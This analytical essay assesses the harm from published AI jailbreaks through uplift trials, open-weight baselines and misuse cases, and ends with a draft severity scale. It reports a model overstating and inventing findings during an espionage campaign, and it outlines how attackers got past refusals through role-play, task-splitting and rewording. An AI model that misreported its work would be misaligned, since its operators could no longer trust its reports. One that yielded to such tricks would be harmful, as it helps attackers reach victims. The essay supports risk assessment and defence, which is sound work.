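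Investigators can still find some successful jailbreaks afterwards by following suspicious accounts, stolen keys or reports from victims. Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the hacking operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This is reasonable evidence that criminals were not using those models on a large scale, since big campaigns involve a lot of traffic and many victims. It is much weaker evidence against misuse by a single careful user who needed only a few answers.

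## Measuring what an attacker gains over other tools

Even a jailbreak that yields correct answers adds nothing if another tool would have worked as well. Researchers use the word uplift for the fourth factor in the chain, the chance of completing the harm with the jailbreak minus the chance without it. Its size depends on which other tools the attacker has. In this example, where every number is invented, four attackers with the same aim obtain the same jailbreak:

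| What the attacker already has | Chance without the jailbreak | Chance with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
| Also a weaker model that answers without a jailbreak | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0.8 points |
| Also a recent open-weight model | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 points |
| Also a skilled human helper | 6.0% | 6.1% | 0.1 points |

Two studies could therefore correctly report uplifts that differ twentyfold for the same jailbreak. To judge the effect of publication, an assessor needs to use as a baseline the tools that would-be attackers could use at the time. A skilled helper belongs in the baseline for a criminal group that employs one, but not for a lone novice.

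The chain also needs a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The jailbreak triples the chance of success for the first attacker in the table, which adds two successes per 100 attempts. If the starting chance were one in 100,000, tripling it would add only two successes per 100,000 attempts.

### Trials in biology

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. At the time, there was little evidence from people doing actual laboratory work.

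*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols or teaching in the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

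The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even hindered people. AI users did tend to get further, however, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

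Multiplying the 1.4 across a whole project would be a mistake. The same statistical model estimated that AI made success on the three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, again with an interval that includes no effect, whereas multiplying 1.42 across three independent tasks would give about 2.9.

The trial was also too small to rule out uplifts that would matter. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The difference in the main outcome was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +6 points. The added chance in the earlier example was a tenth of a point. A trial would need about 315,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, from 2.0% to 2.1%. Nobody will run such a trial,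 so an assessor has to infer small uplifts from partial progress and from tasks that more people complete.

The trial's baseline also differs from the one needed to assess a jailbreak. The internet group could not use any AI, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group used models without safety classifiers, so its members resembled attackers who had already got past those classifiers. The trial therefore estimates what AI with weakened safeguards adds to a search engine. A jailbreak for one of those models would probably add less, because an attacker without it could still use other models and ask the same model the questions it doesn't refuse.

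These results are weak evidence about today's models. Participants mostly used models released by mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. AI users ordered materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that a better model could avoid.

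AI might help less with manual skill. In Hong and colleagues' study, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, apparently because they needed to see the techniques. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

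The trial's results can't be extended to experts, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. It argues that specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. This is plausible, but the review's main example, in which junior researchers successfully edited genes with a purpose-built AI system, doesn't show how much worse they would have done without it.

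AI made a much larger difference on tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had internet access but no AI on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

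The two studies used models of about the same generation, so the difference in their results probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. AI can answer a written question almost entirely by itself, but in a lab experiment a person still has to do physical work such as keeping cells alive. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher on their own than novices who used them. Uplift could therefore grow even if the models don't improve, if people learn to use them better or hand over more of the work.

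In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. If the models already answer such questions, a jailbreak adds almost nothing for those questions. However, participants used the models through the researchers' own tool, and consumer products may have had other safeguards. The figure also dates from 2025. If a developer has since tightened its classifiers, an attacker can get less from its model without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak adds more.

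### Trials in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run a similar trial in hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) assigned 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks from start to finish, with or without AI, between September 2025 and January 2026. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, and most of the uplifts were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds.

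The novices gained most on the early questions of each attack. The researchers think AI gave the novices some basic skills and enough motivation to continue. This uplift could affect the first factor in the chain as well as the fourth, because some people who would never have tried an attack may now try one.

This trial also gives an idea of how much safeguards hinder an attacker. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. A jailbreak would have saved this group, a fifth of all the AI users, some time. It is unclear how many more attacks they would have completed, but the gain from a jailbreak was probably modest for tasks at this level.

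In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. Human participants had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours, even with the chatbots of August 2025.

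The main result of RAND's human trial was already out of date when it was published in May 2026. The later test had no human control group, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. But if a publicly available agent can complete an attack from simple prompts, the baseline for that attack is already high, and a new jailbreak can add little. A jailbreak could still matter for attacks that such an agent refuses or can't complete. Also, nobody was defending the test systems, so an attack would be less likely to succeed against a well-run company.

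The evidence on who gains most is mixed. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse. This seems to contradict the RAND trial, where novices showed the larger gain, but the contest teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. RAND's figures also come from its easiest attack, on which technical participants may have had less room to improve. An assessor should estimate uplift separately for novices and experts rather than assume it always falls as skill rises.

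### Is the information already available?

People who play down jailbreaks often argue that the harmful information is already public, which can mean that a search engine would find it or that another AI model would provide it. Anthropic made the second claim about Fable 5. The two claims need different evidence, because a model can give help that is not on any web page.

The argument that an attacker could find the same information with a search engine is strongest for isolated facts. If a jailbroken model names a chemical that appears in any textbook, it saves the attacker a few minutes. It saves more time when the facts are spread over 50 papers and the attacker has to work out which facts are wrong. Someone who would have given up after a week of searching may carry on if a model assembles the material in an hour. An assessor should therefore set a realistic time limit for participants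 who use only a search engine, and check how many find a complete answer within it.

A model's help with troubleshooting is harder to replace with a search, because a failed experiment may not match any published description. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on difficult troubleshooting questions. But a high score on expert-written questions does not mean a novice can describe a failed experiment clearly enough to get the right advice.

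Tailored advice fits a general method to the attacker's own equipment, materials or target, which a web page can't do. The DNA task in Hong and colleagues' trial needed this kind of help, but the models often gave wrong sequences for it. Models from 2025 were therefore less useful in practice than their ability to tailor advice would suggest, though newer ones may be more reliable.

AI differs most from a public document when it acts as an agent and carries out the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks that also require software skills, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. In a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and executed a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. Claude Code ran the attacks in RAND's second test. In such cases, we can infer little about uplift from the fact that the instructions are public, since most people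 could never have followed them.

The claim that another model would give the same help can cover all these kinds of assistance, so it is potentially the stronger argument. To test it, the assessor runs the same requests on the jailbroken model and the best alternatives, with equal time, money and number of tries, and has experts grade the answers blind. For agents, the comparison should cover whole tasks, because a model that answers individual questions as well as another may still lose track of the task partway through a long attack. The assessor should also account for any accuracy the model loses when jailbroken, since a weaker model that answers freely can be more useful.

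### How open-weight models move the baseline

Open-weight models are often the most important alternative to a jailbroken closed model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that these models are much cheaper to run.

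A jailbreak for a closed model may give attackers a lead of only a few months. If a free model then does the same work equally well, attackers no longer need the jailbreak, even if the developer never fixes it. The uplift from the jailbreak shrinks because more people can get the same help without it, but the total danger hasn't fallen.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models this with a simulation. It uses two curves for an attacker's chance of success after a given time, one with the model's safeguards and one without. When someone releases a universal jailbreak, each attacker already at work keeps their progress, moves to the matching point on the curve without safeguards, and continues from there. The same method can model the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model.

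As an invented example, suppose an attacker's chance of success rises by 0.1 percentage points a month with safeguards and by 0.4 points without them. The attacker starts on the day a jailbreak appears and works for 12 months. The chance reaches 4.8% if the jailbreak keeps working and 1.2% without the jailbreak, so the uplift is 3.6 points.

Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears after five months. An attacker without the jailbreak has a 0.5% chance by then and gains another 2.8 points in the remaining seven months, for a final chance of 3.3%. This cuts the jailbreak's uplift from 3.6 to 1.5 points. The uplift would be 1.2 points with a four-month lag and 2.1 points with a seven-month lag. The jailbreak adds nothing for an attacker who starts after the open-weight model appears. An attacker whose project takes only three months still gets the full uplift of 0.9 points, because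 the project ends before the open-weight model appears.

The lag also varies between tasks. The AISI figure covers hacking, so an assessor shouldn't apply it to biology without further evidence. Some gaps within hacking are also wider. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models and failed at the hardest levels. It also helped, without resistance, with exploit development and attacks.

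A jailbreak for a leading US model therefore gives an attacker little help with exploits that Kimi K3 can already write. It could help a great deal with harder exploits, until an open-weight model can write those too.

A jailbreak can also remain valuable if it keeps working on new models. Suppose a developer releases a better model every four months and the same technique works on each. Open-weight models will eventually match the first model, but by then attackers will be using the technique on a later one. As long as the technique works, attackers will have access to capabilities several months ahead of open-weight models. This is one reason to retest old jailbreaks on every new release.

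Some attackers may also find open-weight models harder to use. Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion parameters, which would take up about 500 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. An attacker can rent suitable hardware or use a hosting company, but this takes some money and skill and may leave records. A jailbreak that works in an ordinary chat window could therefore remain more convenient for a novice, though the difference would matter little to a well-funded group.

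Developers of open-weight models assess their own releases against a baseline that changes as new models come out. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) judges whether Beam adds risk beyond what already exists, and rates the added risk as limited in biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control. On a test of molecular biology, Beam answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, compared with the 33% that the report uses as a reference for human experts. But Kimi K3, which was already available, scored 59.3%. Under this approach, a model can outscore experts and still be rated as adding little risk. The company also notes that the test doesn't cover planning or carrying out experiments.

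The comparison is reasonable for deciding whether one more release makes a difference, but many small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance by 0.02 points over the previous one, each increase looks negligible, but the total is 0.2 points, twice the added chance in the earlier example. The same applies to a series of published jailbreaks. An assessor should use the current baseline to judge one publication, and a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025, to track how the overall risk has changed.

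### Weighing answers by the chance that someone acts on them

Attack success rates treat a working plan for a nuclear device like a working plan for vandalism, although hardly anyone could carry out the first. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose to weigh each harmful answer by how likely someone is to carry it out:

expected harm = severity × chance that the user carries out the harm, given the answer

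An AI model scored severity from 1 to 5. The chance of execution was not observed, so the model also scored the cost of execution, from 1 to 5, as a substitute. A higher cost means that the user needs more expertise, equipment or time, or faces greater legal obstacles, and so is less likely to succeed. People checked a sample of the cost scores.

Chen and colleagues applied the cost scores to harmful requests in the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. The average scores were 1.13 and 1.35, close to the minimum. Requests in four standard safety benchmarks scored about 1.5 times as high on average. The benchmarks therefore contain more ambitious crimes than most users in those conversations ask about.

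The researchers also found that models refused requests less often when the harm would cost little to carry out. For requests of moderate severity, one of OpenAI's open-weight models gave harmful help 34.4% of the time at the lowest cost and never at the highest. Chen and colleagues consider this poor calibration because, when two harms are equally severe, the easier one is more likely to happen. Developers have some reason to take this seriously, since frequent minor harms can add up.

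But the formula doesn't subtract the baseline, which is the harm expected without the model, and subtracting it can reverse the ranking. Suppose a vandal who wants to do $2,000 of damage has a 95% chance of success with or without a chatbot's advice. The expected harm is $1,900, but the model has added none of it. A fraudster who wants to steal $50,000 has a 2.1% chance with a jailbroken model and 2.0% without one. The expected harm is only $1,050, but the model has added $50 of it. People often need the least help with harms that are easy to carry out, so it may be partly justified for models to refuse requests for such help less often.

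Multiplying scores from the five-point scales would also undervalue rare catastrophes. An attack that kills 1,000 people might score 5 for severity and a small scam 1, but the attack is far more than five times as bad. An assessor can still use the scores to sort requests, but calculating a risk requires an actual probability and an estimate of the harm in deaths or dollars.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a related formula, which multiplies a benchmark failure rate by how common the problem is in practice and by the severity of each case. Its example estimates a developer's yearly copyright liability. It assumes that in about 1% of use, someone jailbreaks a model to request copyrighted material. A later step has a probability of about 0.002, which divides the total by 500. This formula has no baseline either. That may be acceptable for liability, since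 a company could owe damages for a copied text that was also available elsewhere, but omitting the baseline would overstate the harm from publishing a jailbreak.

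## Tracing recorded misuse back to a published jailbreak

Trials can estimate what a jailbroken model might add to an attack. Records of real misuse could show whether a published jailbreak has ever contributed to one. To blame a published jailbreak for a recorded harm, an investigator has to establish four links:

1. **Harm:** somebody carried out a harmful act.
2. **AI use:** they used an AI model to do it.
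3. **Need:** they needed a jailbreak, because the model would otherwise have refused the help that mattered.
4. **Source:** they got the jailbreak, directly or through someone else, from a published source.

Victims and police usually know about the harm, but evidence of AI use tends to be in the developer's logs or on the attacker's devices. An attacker who wrote an elaborate prompt may not have needed a jailbreak. To check, the developer can resend the attacker's requests without the jailbreak and see whether the model refuses.

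The hardest part of a trace is proving where the attacker got the jailbreak. An attacker's use of role-play proves little, because anyone can think of claiming a false job. A long prompt that matches a published one word for word is much better evidence, especially if the attacker started using it soon after publication. Even then, the attacker might have found another jailbreak if that prompt had stayed private, so a complete trace would still not measure how much harm publication caused.

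### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and says is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group directed Claude Code at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

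The evidence that AI was used and harm was done is fairly good, but it depends on Anthropic's own account. The company names no victims and gives no technical traces that outsiders could check. Several security researchers complained about this at the time and doubted the 80–90% figure. Anthropic concedes that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. These doubts are mostly about how much Claude contributed, and even if it did only half the work, the group still broke into organisations with its help.

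The group probably needed a jailbreak. Anthropic writes that the operators "had to convince Claude" to take part, which they did by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to the same tasks without the pretence, so the need for a jailbreak isn't proven.

Role-play and splitting up a task are both well-known types of jailbreak, but Anthropic doesn't say where the operators learned them, so we can't trace the misuse to a published jailbreak from its account. A professional espionage group could easily have thought of both without reading about them.

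### Other cases in company reports

Many of the operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 provide good evidence of AI use but little evidence about jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks that spring. The hacktivist breached at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys. A stolen key gets an attacker past access controls and makes the traffic look like somebody else's, but it doesn't stop the model from refusing. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude refused any requests in this campaign, so it's unclear whether the attacker needed a jailbreak.

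There is more evidence that a weapons cell in northern Yemen needed a way around safeguards when it used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all. The members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

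Some people get around a model's objections by rewording their requests, which doesn't require a published technique. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

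*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes a case in which even the use of AI is an inference. Criminals planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, and Google may have prevented it by finding the flaw first. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped, partly because the attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It doesn't think the model was Gemini and doesn't name another. Nobody can establish whether the criminals needed a jailbreak without knowing which model they used.

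The same report describes PROMPTSPY, malicious Android software that sends the contents of a victim's screen to Gemini and follows its instructions on where to tap. The software's built-in prompt gives Gemini a harmless role to get past the safety filters. This is unusually direct evidence, because investigators can read the prompt in the software. They could compare it with published prompts, but Google doesn't report a match.

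OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mainly about scams and covert influence operations. Much of that work is writing friendly messages or political comments, which a chatbot will do for anyone who doesn't mention the purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that an operation may use different models at different stages, so one company's logs may contain the harmless requests while another's contain the jailbreak.

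Microsoft disclosed its best-known case through a lawsuit in early 2025, accusing a network it calls Storm-2139 of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI services, altering what the services could do, and reselling access with instructions for producing forbidden content. The network's customers made sexual images of celebrities without the celebrities' consent. This case comes closer than the espionage cases to establishing a source, since the people who made the images got the method from someone else. But a method sold to customers counts as published only if anyone could obtain it.

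### Help that needed no jailbreak

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and warned him against illegal activity. Neither described a jailbreak, so it would be a mistake to attribute the harm to one.

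Anthropic's biological cases show other ways to get help without a jailbreak. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block the request, because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In another, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu couldn't get help from Anthropic's stronger models and used two weaker ones for weeks. Anthropic judged that these gave limited, mostly clerical help.

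A third case involved a platform for life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. When Claude's classifiers blocked work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, the developer changed the platform to send such requests to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days. For these users, switching models served the same purpose as a jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, so none of these cases establishes a harmful act.

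### The criminal trade

In November 2025 Google reported that the underground market for AI tools had matured that year, and that several products offered help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. Some of these products are sold as independent models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones, as Google found with Xanthorox in February 2026.

One seller of jailbroken access can serve hundreds of customers who never see the prompt, so counting copies of the prompt would badly understate its reach. Tracing misuse is also harder because the developer sees the seller's accounts but not the buyers. The seller could be using a public prompt or one they invented, but they have good reason to prefer a private one, since publication would attract competitors and lead to a fix.

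Some sellers don't provide what they advertise. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic login details. Even when a sale is genuine, investigators still have to connect a buyer to an attack to establish harm.

### How many cases name a published jailbreak

In its accounts of 20 misuse cases, Anthropic never names a public jailbreak, links to one or says that the actor copied one. The cases are GTG-1002 and 19 case studies from the company's September 2026 report: six on hacking, two on influence operations, six on conventional weapons and five on biology. They exclude the report's other seven influence cases, its sections on surveillance, fraud and the copying of models, and all cases from other companies. A possible exception outside these 20 is a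 China-linked group's suspected use of the technique behind Fable 5's suspension, which the worked case below discusses.

The clearest link to published jailbreaks comes from failed attempts. Google (2025) found that people misusing Gemini had tried "publicly available jailbreak prompts" without success. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* adds that the wider investigation found government-backed groups from more than 20 countries misusing the chatbot. Computer Weekly describes one failed attempt in which Gemini supplied harmless code for converting data but refused to provide it in another programming language. Gemini then refused to help with a tool for knocking websites offline, and the user gave up.

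| Case | Harm | AI use | Need for a jailbreak | Published source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Yes | Yes | Probable | Not shown |
| Hacktivist with stolen keys | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Weapons cell in Yemen | Failed rocket test | Yes | Probable for some requests | Not shown |
| Mass attack that Google may have stopped | Planned | Probable | Unknown | Unknown |
| PROMPTSPY | Malware built, victims unclear | Yes | Probable | Not shown |
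| Storm-2139 | Yes | Yes | Probable | Supplied by others, not shown to be public |
| Las Vegas explosion | Yes | Yes | No sign of one | Does not apply |
| Orthopoxvirus application | None known | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Public prompts tried on Gemini | None known | Yes | Tried and failed | Yes |

Anthropic does name other public tools, reporting that several groups used PentAGI, a freely available framework for running hacking agents, or similar software. This suggests that it might also name a public jailbreak if it recognised one. But naming a jailbreak that still works would advertise it, which is less of a concern with a well-known hacking tool.

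### What the lack of traced cases shows

The absence of traced cases is strong evidence only if such cases would probably become public. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI model, find the jailbreak, match it to a published source and then say so. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50%, 40%, 50%, 20% and 25%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded:

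0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005

Only one case in 200 would then become public as a traced case. If N cases happened and each has an independent chance q of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none is (1 − q)^N. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that published jailbreaks have contributed to 20 harmful acts or to none, and then finds no traced cases:

| Chance that each case becomes public | Chance of hearing about none if 20 happened | Assessor's new probability that 20 happened |
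|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 47% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% |
| 50% | About one in a million | Almost zero |

If each case of misuse has a 0.5% chance of being traced to the published jailbreak, finding no traced cases barely changes the assessor's estimate of how much misuse occurred. Even if there were 600 cases, there would be about a 5% chance that none would be traced.

The chance that a misuse case is published is unknown, but published cases are clearly a small selection. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only those with enough detail to classify. The September 2026 report has six detailed hacking cases, covering about nine months. Six in 832 is not a publication rate, because the periods differ and one group can hold many accounts.

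Guru and colleagues sorted 13,873 observations using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do to computer systems. Its categories cover actions such as writing malware or stealing passwords, not how a user got a chatbot to help. An analysis like this could therefore include hundreds of people who used published jailbreaks without showing that any of them did.

Some types of harm are also more likely than others to become public. Victims of a scam rarely learn whether a chatbot wrote the messages, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe such crimes are. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written with AI. Investigators of a buyer's attack may find no trace of AI use, because the buyer never used a model.

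A mass-casualty attack would be much harder to miss. Investigators would search the attacker's devices, as they did in Las Vegas, where police announced the use of ChatGPT within a week. No mass-casualty attack is known to have depended on a jailbreak, which is good evidence that few or none have. But it is weaker evidence about the risk, because a few years will usually pass without a rare event. If published jailbreaks caused an average of 0.03 such attacks a year, as in the earlier example, there would be a 91% chance of seeing none in three years. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be 41%.

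The calculation with q also assumes that each case has an independent chance of becoming public. If every company has a policy of never naming a jailbreak that worked, none of the cases will become public, whether there are 20 or one. Companies have less reason to keep quiet about failed attempts, which make their safeguards look good. The Gemini attempts fit that pattern, but one example can't show how common it is.

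### What companies share with each other

Companies may know of traced cases that the public doesn't. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, and about threats, which include the people or groups who try to manipulate models and technical signs of their activity. The agreement also covers capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

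In principle, members could match reports of jailbreaks with reports of threats. For example, one company might report a jailbreak, and another might recognise the prompt in the logs of a group it had just banned. The forum's public description doesn't say whether anyone does this, how many jailbreaks members have reported or how quickly they fixed them.

Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with the affected AI companies and government authorities. In its public account, it withheld the names of the research institutions and countries in all five biological cases, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Outside assessors also can't see the prompts or account logs, which they would need to check whether a jailbreak came from a published source.

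## Rating a jailbreak's severity

Companies that tell each other about jailbreaks also need to say which ones are urgent, but they had no common scale until July 2026. Two developers could disagree about whether a finding was critical or trivial without explaining what they had measured. Anthropic proposed a scale soon after Fable 5 came back from its suspension, so that developers and governments could describe a jailbreak's risk in the same terms.

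Software security has had a severity scale since 2005, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. A rater answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether they need a password. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 or more count as critical. A company with thousands of unpatched flaws can sort them by score and use the same scores when discussing flaws with its suppliers.

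Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme are helping to draft the proposal. CVSS is an imperfect model for jailbreaks because its base score describes a flaw in a particular piece of code, while a jailbreak's severity depends on what the model can do and what else the attacker could use.

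### Anthropic's draft scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). To assign a level, a rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

**Capability gain** is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Anthropic lowers the score if only some of the output works and only an expert can tell which. For example, a jailbreak that produces ten convincing wrong answers for every two correct ones would lose points.

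**Breadth** is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.

**Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to run an attack with it. Skill here means skill with language models, as distinct from the hacking skill that capability gain covers. A long, unreliable prompt that eventually produces expert attack code could score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

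**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets full marks if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. SecurityBrief UK describes an intermediate level for techniques that standard red-teaming would find. A simple trick that a researcher reports in confidence seems to qualify for both full marks and 0, and Anthropic will need to settle which applies.

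If capability gain is zero, the rater stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives an initial level, which the rater can raise but not lower. Anthropic says the rater might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer has no quick fix, or the jailbreak could combine with another unfixed one to do more damage.

Anthropic published the scale alongside a list of what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block, which helps a rater decide whether a jailbreak has unblocked anything important. Ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems are prohibited uses. Penetration testing and writing exploits are high-risk dual use, because security professionals do them every day, and Anthropic expects to block them until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk, and debugging is benign.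 Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count as a cyber risk, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. When a dark-web user boasted of extracting Fable 5's system prompt, that part of the claim would not have raised the severity rating.

Anthropic intends each level to be "several times" more serious than the one below, but doesn't fix the ratio. A CJS-4 jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if each step triples the risk, and 1,000 times as serious if each step multiplies it by ten. A company therefore can't use the levels to decide whether one critical jailbreak matters more than 100 low ones.

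### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that a huge number of Java programs use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It has the maximum CVSS score of 10.

Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two of its three scenarios are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. Capability gain is therefore well above zero, and the rater goes on to the other axes. If the technique can find only Log4Shell, it scores 0 for breadth, which keeps the total down. But the rater may then raise the level, because a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is a listed reason to do so.

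In the remaining scenario, someone uses a jailbreak to get a present-day model to find the same flaw, Log4Shell. The model's output is the same as before, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain over that baseline is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the prompt is public, works every time and needs no skill.

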